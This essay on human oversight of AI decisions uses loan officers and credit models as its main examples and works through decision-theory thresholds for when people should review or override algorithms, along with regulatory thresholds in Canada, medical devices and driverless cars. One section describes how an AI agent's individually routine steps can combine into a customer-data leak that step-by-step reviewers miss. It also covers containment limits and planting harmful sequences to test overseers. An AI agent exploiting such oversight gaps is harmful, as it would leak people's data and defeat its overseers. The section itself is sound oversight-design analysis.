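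Making people decide before they see the advice should weaken a score's influence on how they read the file. According to Sterz and colleagues, this seems to work in part, though people like the system less. It also gives the bank a continuous record of how well its officers do without the model. But people can still react strongly to advice after making a first judgment, as they did in the dot experiment, where everyone guessed before seeing the algorithm's estimate. The bank also loses any time the model was supposed to save, since an officer has to read the whole file to form her own view. Pooling her first judgment with the model's, as in the study of medical diagnoses, may make better use of that time than letting her revise it.

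Inserted errors can train officers as well as test them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. Officers who keep seeing the model fail may lose faith in it altogether, as Dietvorst's participants did, but results from a further 302 people in the dot experiment suggest that this isn't inevitable. These participants had both the explanation and the feedback. In every second round the dots were evenly spread, which made the algorithm accurate, and participants followed it more closely in those rounds. The inserted errors should therefore follow a pattern that officers can learn, such as trouble with foreign payslips, and officers should find out afterwards which ones they missed.

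Strong indirect evidence supports caseload limits. Time pressure can stop people from taking in the information they need and, in extreme cases, from pressing the button before the option disappears. But a general study can't establish whether a bank's limit should be 20 files a day or 60, because that depends on the files, the screen and the model's errors. The bank has to find out by varying the workload in its own test.

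Software could also reduce the caseload by choosing which results a person reviews. Sterz and colleagues describe a tool that would set aside job applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that the overseer could concentrate on the rest. This makes the overseer's task manageable, but it moves part of the oversight into the tool. A tester should therefore plant some errors among the cases the tool sets aside.

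### When the AI acts faster than a person can check

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and acts on its own between them. A bank might use one to handle the paperwork for loan applications, such as requesting payslips, querying credit bureaus, updating records and sending letters. Having a person review each output works well for overseeing a credit model but poorly for overseeing an agent.

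Suppose the agent performs 600 actions an hour and asks an officer to approve one in ten, which is one request a minute. If one request in 500 would cause harm, she approves harmless ones for more than eight hours, on average, before a harmful one appears, which makes it very easy to become complacent.

The bank could require approval only for actions with serious consequences, which might reduce requests to six an hour. The reviewer could then read each one properly, but would still see only one step at a time. An agent might open a customer's file, copy it into a spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet to an outside contractor. Each step can be routine, but the combination is harmful because it sends the customer's data outside the bank. It would help if the agent submitted its whole plan for approval at the start, provided it had to ask again before departing from it.

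Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact, because the agents' combined behaviour can be hard to interpret. They suggest that such systems may also need containment, meaning limits that people set before the system is used. The bank's agent might be able to open only the files of current applicants, email only those applicants, send at most 50 letters an hour and never release money. These limits work at the agent's speed and don't depend on anyone's attention. But they cover only harms that somebody foresaw. If the bank lets officers lift the limits on request, it will also soon have a stream of requests again.

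Reviewing the agent's log afterwards can reveal patterns that no single request would show. This works well for actions the bank can undo, such as a wrong entry in an address field. It works less well for an email containing someone's medical details, because the bank can't undo the disclosure once the recipient has read it.

A bank can sometimes give staff more time to catch errors by delaying an action's effects. Suppose the agent starts sending ten wrong refusals a minute, and an officer needs ten minutes to respond to the alarm. By then, 100 letters have gone out. If the bank holds each letter for an hour before sending it, none will have gone out by then, and most applicants will hardly notice the delay. This doesn't work for blocking a fraudulent payment, which the agent has to do at once.

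The test for loan officers needs some changes to work for an agent. The bank would run the agent in a copy of its systems, plant harmful sequences of actions among ordinary ones, and record whether the officer stops them and how long she takes. The time matters because an officer who notices every planted leak 40 minutes after the email was sent has a catch rate of 100 percent but has prevented no leaks. The bank would also count how often she stops a harmless task, the equivalent of a false override.

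## How does decision theory choose between a person and an algorithm?

Once a bank has measured how often its officers correct the model's errors and how often they replace its correct decisions with wrong ones, it can calculate whether their review is worthwhile. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, assigns a number to how bad each kind of error is and weights it by how often that error occurs. For a single application, the same calculation gives the level of model confidence below which an officer should decide.

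### Meehl and the broken leg

The question is much older than today's AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can study the file and form a judgment, or a clerk can put the facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that tested both methods, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, even though many of the formulas could have been better.

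Later studies mostly found the same. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies, no more than 5 percent of which favoured the clinician. One likely reason is that formulas are consistent, giving a missed payment, for example, the same weight every time. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, he also had to defend the comparison itself against a range of objections.

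The best-known argument for overruling a formula comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Tuesday night, and it is right in most weeks. Someone who knows that the professor broke his leg that morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind the formula, but anyone can infer that he will probably stay home.

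But people see exceptions like the broken leg too often. A loan officer may think that an odd job title or a nervous voice on the phone makes an applicant a special case, when the model's prediction would have been right anyway. Meehl advised overruling the formula when the reason is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. That is sensible, but a bank still has to work out how often its loan officers should overrule the model in less clear cases.

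### Expected loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, such as €5,000 for a loan that the borrower doesn't repay. The expected loss of a decision is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A loan with a 10 percent chance of costing the bank €5,000 has an expected loss of €500.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses this method to choose between a person and an automatic system for detecting faults. The calculation uses each one's rates of missed faults and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and how common faults are. At the bank, the "fault" is an applicant who would default.

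The model in the first example approves 40 of 100 future defaulters and refuses 60 of 900 good payers. Suppose an officer working without the model would approve only 30 of the defaulters but refuse 135 of the good payers. A bad loan costs the bank €5,000 and a lost customer costs it €500.

| Who decides 1,000 applications | Bad loans | Good payers refused | Total errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
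| The model | 40 | 60 | 100 | €230,000 |
| The officer | 30 | 135 | 165 | €217,500 |

The officer makes 65 more errors than the model but costs the bank less, because she approves ten fewer bad loans. Before counting her time, she saves the bank €12,500, or €12.50 per application, so the bank should prefer her only if her time costs less than €12.50 per application. If a bad loan cost less than 7.5 times as much as a lost customer, the model would be the better choice even if she worked for free.

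The answer also depends on how many applicants would default. With the same error rates but only 20 defaulters in 1,000, a bad loan would have to cost about 41 times as much as a lost customer for the officer to be the better choice. A bank therefore can't use one branch's result at another without checking who applies there.

The losses from a false positive and a false negative also determine the bank's lending cut-off. The bank should refuse an applicant if the probability of default exceeds the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the two losses. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses this standard result as its baseline. With losses of €500 and €5,000, the cut-off is 500/5,500, or about 9 percent. The 20 percent cut-off in the first example would be right for a bank that considers a bad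 loan four times as costly as a lost customer.

### When does review pay?

An overseer starts from the model's output, so the calculation needs her catch rate and false override rate. It uses these quantities:

- e, the algorithm's error rate
- d, the overseer's catch rate
- f, her false override rate
- L1, the loss from a wrong output that nobody corrects
- L0, the loss from a right output that she spoils
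- c, the cost of reviewing one case.

Without review, the expected loss per case is e·L1. With review, the errors she misses cost e·(1−d)·L1, the errors she adds cost (1−e)·f·L0, and her time costs c. Review lowers the expected loss if

e·d·L1 > (1−e)·f·L0 + c.

The left side is what her corrections save. The right side is the damage she does plus her cost. (The formula assumes that changing a wrong output makes it right. That holds for approving or refusing a loan, but not for choosing among twelve diagnoses.)

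Suppose a larger bank makes 10,000 loan decisions and its model gets 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. Its officers have a catch rate of 40 percent and a false override rate of 3 percent, so they correct 200 of the 500 wrong results and wrongly overturn 285 of the 9,500 right ones. That leaves 585 errors, 85 more than the model would have made without review.

If the two losses are equal and review costs nothing, the condition simplifies to f < e·d/(1−e), so the officers' false override rate must stay below about 2.1 percent. If the bank buys a better model with an error rate of 1 percent, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent, because 10,000 decisions would contain only 100 errors to catch and 9,900 correct results that officers could wrongly override. Officers who improved the old model's results could therefore make the new model's results worse without changing how they work.

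A quicker check is to count how many overrides were right. The officers made 485 overrides, of which 200, or 41 percent, were right. With equal losses and free review, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. A bank can use this measure to apply Meehl's advice, provided it can find out which overrides were right.

The two losses needn't be equal. If the model tends to approve too many people, most of its errors are bad loans, while an officer who overrides it mostly turns away good payers. Suppose a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost good customer, so L1 = 5·L0. Correcting the model's errors then saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.1 times L0 per case, and overturning its correct decisions costs 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285 times L0. Before the cost of review, the officers' overrides break even if one in six is right. With these figures, review is worthwhile if it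 costs less than 0.0715·L0 per case, or about €36 if a lost customer costs the bank €500.

An organisation that already reviews everything can ask what it would lose by stopping. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) does this for fraud detection. Say a payment company reviews 1,000 payments and considers letting software decide 900 of them. The software would approve €4,000 of fraud, of which the reviewers would have caught 75 percent, so the company loses €3,000. It would also block €8,000 of fraud, of which the reviewers would have missed a quarter, so the company gains €2,000. Wrongly blocked customers cost another €500. The company is €1,500 worse off before counting the 900 reviews it saves, so automation pays if a review costs more than about €1.67. (The numbers are invented, but the terms are those in the paper's formula.)

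### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The bank can also review only the decisions the model is least confident about. Suppose the 1,000 least certain of the 10,000 decisions contain 300 of the 500 errors, and the officers' catch rate and false override rate stay the same.

| Which cases officers review | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoilt | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
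| All 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| The 1,000 least certain | 120 | 21 | 401 |
| The other 9,000 | 80 | 264 | 684 |

Having officers review only the tenth of files where the model is uncertain removes 99 errors, while having them review every file adds 85. The model is wrong on 30 percent of the uncertain files, so officers find many errors to correct. It is wrong on about 2 percent of the rest, where officers introduce more errors than they correct.

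The saving also limits what the bank should pay per review. If each error costs €1,000 and 1,000 reviews remove 99 errors, each review is worth €99 on average. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* derives a similar limit for systems that refer a case whenever the evidence doesn't single out one answer.

The example's weak assumption is that officers do as well on uncertain files as on other files. Files that are hard for the model to classify may be hard for officers too. If their catch rate on these files were 20 percent and their false override rate 10 percent, they would correct 60 errors and add 70, and the bank would again be better off without them. But they might instead do better than usual, since they would have ten times as long for each file.

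Selective review also depends on whether the model is less certain about the cases it gets wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. The difference is 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks, which a buyer comparing only accuracy wouldn't have expected.

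*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if officers have time for only a fixed number of files, the organisation should refer the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the ones the model is least certain about. It should stop early if no remaining referral would save money. Suppose an officer gets 8 percent of files wrong and a review costs €50. The model has a 30 percent chance of error on a small decision, where a mistake costs €1,000, and a 12 percent chance on a large one, where a mistake costs €20,000. Referring the small decision saves an expected (0.30 − 0.08) × €1,000 − €50 = €170, and referring the large one saves €750. The organisation should therefore refer the large one first, even though the model is more certain about it.

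*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets the cut-offs for automatic acceptance and automatic rejection to suit a fixed review budget. A manager can recalculate the best cut-offs for different budgets to see what an additional reviewer would achieve. But the framework counts false positives only among the automatic acceptances, as if reviewers never made any. A bank that used it with the officers above would overestimate what each of them adds.

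### Chow's rule

In the 1950s, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters. A machine could guess at a smudged letter or reject it, and researchers call the second choice the reject option. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for choosing between guessing and rejecting.

If the penalty for rejecting a case and leaving it to a person is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the algorithm should answer only when its best answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, so the algorithm should answer whether the probability is 88 percent or 96 percent. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that rejecting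 a yes-or-no case never makes sense if the penalty for doing so is more than half the penalty for an error, because tossing a coin would have a lower expected penalty.

Chow's rule gives rejection a fixed price and doesn't ask who handles the case next. At the bank an officer does, and she can be wrong too. Let q be the probability that the model's output is right, h the probability that the officer gets the case wrong, L the loss per error and c the cost of her time. If the model decides, the expected loss is (1−q)·L. If the officer decides, it is h·L + c. Referral is better when (1−q)·L > h·L + c, which rearranges to

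q < 1 − h − c/L.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves this version. If an officer gets 8 percent of cases wrong, a review costs €50 and each error costs €10,000, the threshold is 1 − 0.08 − 50/10,000 = 0.915, or 91.5 percent.

| Model's confidence | Expected loss if the model decides | Expected loss if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | €1,500 | €850 |
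| 91.5% | €850 | €850 |
| 95% | €500 | €850 |

Changing the inputs shows which of them matter.

| Officer's error rate | Loss per error | Refer if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | €1,000 | 87% |
| 8% | €10,000 | 91.5% |
| 8% | €1,000,000 | 92% |
| 2% | €10,000 | 97.5% |
| 15% | €10,000 | 84.5% |

Making an error a hundred times as costly, from €10,000 to €1 million, raises the threshold by only half a percentage point. However large the loss, the threshold never exceeds 1 − h, where h is the officer's error rate. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to give a decision to a person, contrary to the common view. If the model is 95 percent sure and the officer gets 8 percent of such cases wrong, higher stakes are a reason to leave the case with the model. Higher stakes do justify spending more on the review. If a second officer or another hour reduced the error rate to 2 percent,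 the threshold would rise to nearly 98 percent.

No single threshold suits every decision, because mistakes differ in cost. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* makes the cost of an error depend on the model's output. A wrong approval results in a bad loan, while a wrong refusal loses a customer. If these cost the bank €10,000 and €1,000, and the same mistake by an officer costs as much, the bank should refer approvals to the officer when the model's confidence is below 91.5 percent, and refusals when it is below 87 percent. An applicant might put a much higher figure on a wrongful refusal than the bank does, and the formula doesn't determine which figure to use.

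The rule also assumes that the officer decides each file from scratch. If she reviews the model's output instead, the chance that an error remains after her review depends on how likely the output is to be wrong. The bank can then apply the earlier break-even condition to each file, with e as the probability of error in that file. If losses are equal and review is free, she should see any file where the model's confidence is below d/(d+f), where d is her catch rate and f is her false override rate. With d at 40 percent and f at 3 percent, this threshold is about 93 percent.

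Some organisations can't or won't specify how bad each kind of error is. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that they set a maximum error rate for the answers that AI releases without review, then automate as much as that limit allows. Experts have to evaluate a sample of the AI's answers to show that a policy meets the limit. If they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the organisation can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. This avoids an argument over how bad a wrongful refusal is, but somebody still has to choose the maximum error rate.

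### Measuring the officer's errors and the model's confidence

The bank has to measure h on the kind of case it will refer. Suppose officers get 8 percent of all applications wrong but 15 percent of the difficult ones. If the bank used the overall figure, it would refer a difficult file on which the model is 90 percent sure. The expected loss would be 0.15 × €10,000 + €50 = €1,550, compared with €1,000 if the model decided. Files closest to the threshold matter most, because moving the threshold changes who decides them.

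The model's confidence also has to be calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Suppose the model reports 95 percent confidence for a group of files but gets only 85 percent of them right. The rule leaves these files with the model, at an expected loss of €1,500 each, when an officer would have cost the bank €850 per file. The bank can check calibration by collecting past outputs with a reported confidence of about 95 percent and counting how many were right. As with other tests, this is easier for approvals than for refusals.

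The confidence score must also apply to the whole decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that a calibrated score for a small piece of text isn't automatically calibrated for the document. If software reads 20 figures from a tax return and each has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 82 percent. A bank with a threshold of between 82 and 99 percent would fail to refer the return to a person if it compared that threshold with the score for a single figure.

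When confidence scores are unreliable, a stricter threshold doesn't always reduce errors among the cases the model keeps. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of output. Hendrickx and colleagues extend the point to regions of the data. Using a single threshold assumes that a 90 percent confidence score is equally reliable for every kind of applicant. If the model is overconfident about newcomers to the country, the bank could set a higher threshold for them or recalibrate their scores. Either approach requires enough data on newcomers, and a shortage of that data probably caused the overconfidence.

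Low confidence can also have two causes. Hendrickx and colleagues call a case ambiguous when the available facts don't determine the answer, for instance because only half of the applicants with a certain income and payment history repay. A case is novel when it differs too much from anything in the training data. If the missing fact isn't in the file, neither more training data nor an officer reading the same file can resolve an ambiguous case. The officer would have to ask the applicant. She may already know enough to decide a novel case, for example because she has seen foreign payslips before.

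Many models can't detect unfamiliar cases. A model trained only to separate defaulters from good payers may make a high-confidence prediction about an applicant unlike any in its training data, and a confidence threshold then won't refer her to a person. The bank needs a separate filter that compares each application with the training data.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule adds a threshold to a model that has already been trained. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed training the model to account for the person who receives its referrals, an approach they call learning to defer.

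Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but often misses melanomas without pigment. A reject option would refer these cases to a doctor because the model's predictions for them are uncertain. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting these melanomas, the patient is better off with the model's prediction. A doctor who knows a particular disease very well, however, should see cases of it even when the model's confidence is fairly high. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

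They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, with software simulating the human decision-maker. In one test, they reversed 30 percent of the simulated judge's decisions about younger defendants. The model learned to refer more older defendants and fewer younger ones to the judge. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the judge alone, even though the judge was less accurate overall than the model. Ordinary rejection did not account for the judge's unreliability with younger defendants and improved accuracy less.

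No people took part in the experiment. The simulated judge's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which no real judge could know in advance. The experiment shows that the method can use a difference in skill if there is one, but it doesn't show how large such differences are in a courtroom.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and referral carries no penalty, the best rule is to refer a case if the expert is at least as likely as the model to get it right. They argue that it is better to train the model and the referral rule together than to train the model, estimate how often the expert is right on each kind of case, and then compare the expert with the model.

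A simple model can't be good at everything, so it can help to train it together with the rule that refers cases to a person. Suppose a bank's officers are excellent at judging self-employed applicants, whose finances follow complicated patterns, but mediocre with salaried ones. A simple model trained on all applicants will compromise between the groups and may do badly on both. If the bank trains the model and the referral rule together, the model can be fitted to salaried applicants, because the officers will handle the self-employed.

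Mozannar and Sontag treat "refer to the expert" as an additional answer the model can give. For each past case, the training procedure rewards the model for the right answer. It also rewards referral, but only if the expert got that case right. The procedure needs a record of experts' decisions on cases with known outcomes, but no explicit description of what the experts are good at.

A bank that uses this method gets a model suited to its current staff. If the loan officer who understood self-employed applicants retires, the referral rule will keep sending their applications to someone who may not understand them. The model can't easily handle these applications instead, because it wasn't trained to judge them. It may also be less accurate across all applications than a rival's model, even if the bank gets better results by combining it with its own officers. The accuracy figure that providers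 must declare under the AI Act describes the model alone, so it wouldn't reflect those better results.

To make decisions fairer, Madras and colleagues also suggest referring fewer cases from a group to a human decision-maker who is biased against it. This could protect immigrants from a prejudiced loan officer, but a person would then consider fewer of their applications. The bank would do better to deal with the officer's prejudice.

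### Sending part of a case to a person

Sometimes an officer needs to judge only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide a case into parts, have an AI assess all of them, and calculate which ones a person should also assess.

Under the simplest assumptions, the value of asking a person about one part of a case depends on how much their assessment varies in ways that the AI's doesn't predict, and how much this unpredicted variation helps to forecast the final outcome. Suppose the bank's AI always rates job security one point higher than officers do. The disagreement is large, but the bank can subtract a point without asking the officers. If the AI gives nearly the same rating to every letter explaining a missed payment, while officers' ratings differ widely and help to predict who repays, the officers should read the letters.

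Tan and colleagues tried this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and predicted each paper's average score. When they used human assessments of three well-chosen aspects and AI assessments of all ten, their average error was within 0.013 points of what it was with all ten human assessments. Choosing the aspects by importance alone, or by how much people and AI disagreed, worked substantially worse.

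The result is probably optimistic. The researchers used a language model to extract ratings of each aspect from existing reviews of whole papers, so no reviewer assessed only three aspects. Someone who has read a whole paper may judge its originality better than someone who is asked only about originality. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have worked as well here as a rule that adapts to each submission.

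### When the person decides what to delegate

In the arrangements so far, software or a fixed rule decides who gets each case. But often a person decides whether to hand a task over, and may not know enough to choose well. A driver who switches on automatic steering can't see the driveway hidden around the bend. The road looks to her like any other quiet road, so she has to treat it the same way.

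Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study how to design an algorithm for a person who chooses which cases to delegate to it. She groups cases that look alike to her and delegates a group if the algorithm performs better on it, on average, than she does. She doesn't review the algorithm's decisions on those cases. The most accurate algorithm may not be the best one for her.

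In an invented example, half of a bank's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and an officer misjudges 10 percent of each group.

| Algorithm | Errors on salaried | Errors on self-employed | Errors if it decides everything | What the officer delegates | Errors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 12% | 12% | 12% | Nothing | 10% |
| Specialist | 4% | 25% | 14.5% | Salaried applicants | 7% |

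The generalist is more accurate by itself, but this officer never has a reason to delegate to it. The specialist is less accurate overall, yet delegating some cases to it lowers the combined error rate from 10 to 7 percent. She gets this benefit only if she knows where the specialist is weak. If she judged it by its overall error rate, she would delegate nothing to it either.

Designers can work toward the best algorithm by observing which cases people delegate, improving the algorithm on those cases, and repeating. Greenwood and colleagues find in simulations that this often works quite well but can get stuck on a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. Finding the best design is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast enough for every large problem. They find efficient methods for some simpler situations, such as when the person or the algorithm can observe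 only a few features of a case.

Some people see the AI's confidence but make every decision themselves. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that the best cut-off for the AI's confidence can then depend on the person's own confidence. For example, a loan officer might approve a loan at a predicted repayment chance of at least 70 percent if she thinks the applicant looks solid, but require 90 percent if she has doubts.

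This simple pattern holds if the officer's and the model's confidence in repayment are aligned, meaning that repayment never becomes less likely as either rises. Calibration doesn't guarantee this alignment. According to earlier work that Corvelo Benz and colleagues cite, even a rational person who trusts a calibrated model more when its confidence is higher may never reach the best decisions.

Alignment also makes the cut-offs easier to learn from experience. If an officer has five levels of confidence and the model has 100, she might have to learn the right decision for each of 500 combinations without alignment, but she needs only five cut-offs with it. However, the analysis assumes that she eventually sees the outcome whatever she decides. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive later finds out whether they were the right ones. A loan officer finds out only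 about the applicants she approved, so if her cut-offs are too strict, she may never correct them from experience alone.

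## Which numerical thresholds are proposed or already in use?

Article 14 of the AI Act gives no number for when a person must decide, and the referral rule from decision theory gives one only after an organisation enters its own costs and error rates. Some governments, regulators and researchers have set numerical thresholds themselves. Canada uses a score for how much a system's decisions could affect people. Medical and transport regulators use measures of how well the system performs, and a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used the level of risk found in each woman's images.

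### Canada's impact score

Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire before they let software make or support decisions about the public. The May 2026 version of this questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data are worth up to 55 points, and questions about the effects on people are worth up to 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

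Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts or protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these points may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Points out of 169 (rounding to whole percentages) | Who makes the final decision |
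|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | The system may |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | 44–85 | The system may |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | 86–127 | A person must |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | 128–169 | A person must |

The last column follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where people intervene. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. A draft of the changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between Levels II and III. It also proposed that people take part in quality assurance at the lower levels and be able to override the system. The government's *Progress on AI in government* lists transparency, accountability and testing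 among the main improvements, and mentions no change to who makes the final decision.

Canada's immigration department has a system that handles requests from foreign students in the country to extend their study permits. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* dates the release of its assessment to 12 November 2025. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), the system scored 58 points for risk and 69 for mitigation. With the current maximums, the calculation runs as follows:

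1. The mitigation score is 69 out of 77, or 90 percent, so the department gets the deduction.
2. The risk score falls by 15 percent, from 58 to 49.3.
3. As a share of 169, that is 29 percent, which puts the system in Level II.

The department could therefore have let the system decide alone, but an officer checks every applicant for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision. The system confirms that routine applicants meet the requirements of the student programme and passes all other files to an officer. It never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* describes a similar division of work for most of the department's automated tools, although the one for electronic travel authorisations can give final approval to some applicants by itself.

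A rule that lets software approve but never refuse divides the work between software and officers without using a score. It suits cases where a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval. The software can still approve someone who doesn't qualify, and an officer can reverse that approval only if she notices the mistake.

The cut-offs in Canada's scale are quarters of the maximum score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it consulted public institutions, academics and civil society when developing the questionnaire, but it doesn't explain why a person becomes necessary at 51 percent and not at 40 or 60. The weighting also has odd consequences. A system with the highest possible score for its effects on people and for its type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points, or 36 percent. That would put it at Level II, where a person doesn't have to make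 the final decision. A real system would score points in other areas too, but it would need 26 more to reach Level III.

The deduction can also remove the requirement that a person make the decision. A system with 95 risk points, or 56 percent, stays in Level III if it has 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd qualifies it for the deduction, which lowers its score to 48 percent and puts it in Level II. That extra point can come from consultation or privacy measures, neither of which makes the system's output more accurate. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so it benefits from not finding out.

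The scale avoids one weakness of European data protection law. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't escape it by having someone sign the result. Departments also have to publish their assessments, so an implausibly low score could embarrass the department that gave it. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review any system at Level II or above.

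### A diagnosis without a doctor

Regulators of medical devices start with whether the system works, which doesn't affect an impact score. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system it had allowed to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the others are tested again in a year.

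The company's trial had two preset goals, one for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and one for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears).

| | Goal | Trial result | Errors per 1,000 patients at the goal | Errors per 1,000 patients at the trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 15 missed | 13 missed |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 158 sent to a specialist needlessly | 84 sent to a specialist needlessly |

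(The last two columns assume that 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, which is an invented figure.)

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites for the trial and had full results for 819. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated from the raw counts because they adjust for the extra high-risk patients recruited. The measured sensitivity beat the goal, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be slightly below the goal.

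With a sensitivity goal of 85 percent, the software could send home up to 15 in every 100 people who need a specialist. The FDA noted at the time that about half of Americans with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so for many patients the alternative was no examination. It makes sense to set a higher goal for sensitivity than for specificity, since a missed disease can lead to loss of sight, which is much worse than spending an afternoon on a needless visit to a specialist.

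The two numbers determine whether the software may work alone for all patients who fit its instructions. A separate rule determines which individual cases go to a person. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the software gives no result and the patient needs a specialist examination. This happened to about 4 percent of the patients in the trial, and a clinic with worse cameras or less practised staff would probably refer more. The trial compared the software with an expert reading of better photographs, not with the doctors whom patients would otherwise have seen, so it showed that the system met its goals but not that it performs better than a person.

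### How safe must a driverless car be?

Automated cars can be compared with human drivers, but there is much more disagreement about which driver to use. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data, careful human driving and the state of the technology. A footnote gives a possible target of no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

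This number is usable but only indicative. A manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that they leave no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. If it can't show this, it doesn't get approval, and a person has to keep driving.

A limit of one death per ten million hours is also too low to test directly. A fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to show with about 95 percent confidence that its true rate was below the limit. That would take a hundred cars 34 years of driving day and night. The software would have changed many times by then, so the old hours would be weak evidence of the new version's safety. In practice, a manufacturer has to infer the death rate from simulations, track tests and less serious crashes.

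The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for approved vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it gives no figure for how often such drivers crash. While an approved vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not responsible for how the car moves, and the company behind the system is. If a vehicle is not approved, the person driving it has the usual legal responsibilities of a driver.

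"Careful and competent" is stricter than "average", because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers as a whole cause four deaths per billion kilometres, careful drivers cause two, and an automated system causes three. The system would fail the British comparison, although the roads would become safer if average drivers switched to it and more dangerous if careful drivers did. The Act partly accounts for this with a second aim, that road safety as a whole should be better with automated vehicles than without them, but it has no rule for cases where the two aims conflict.

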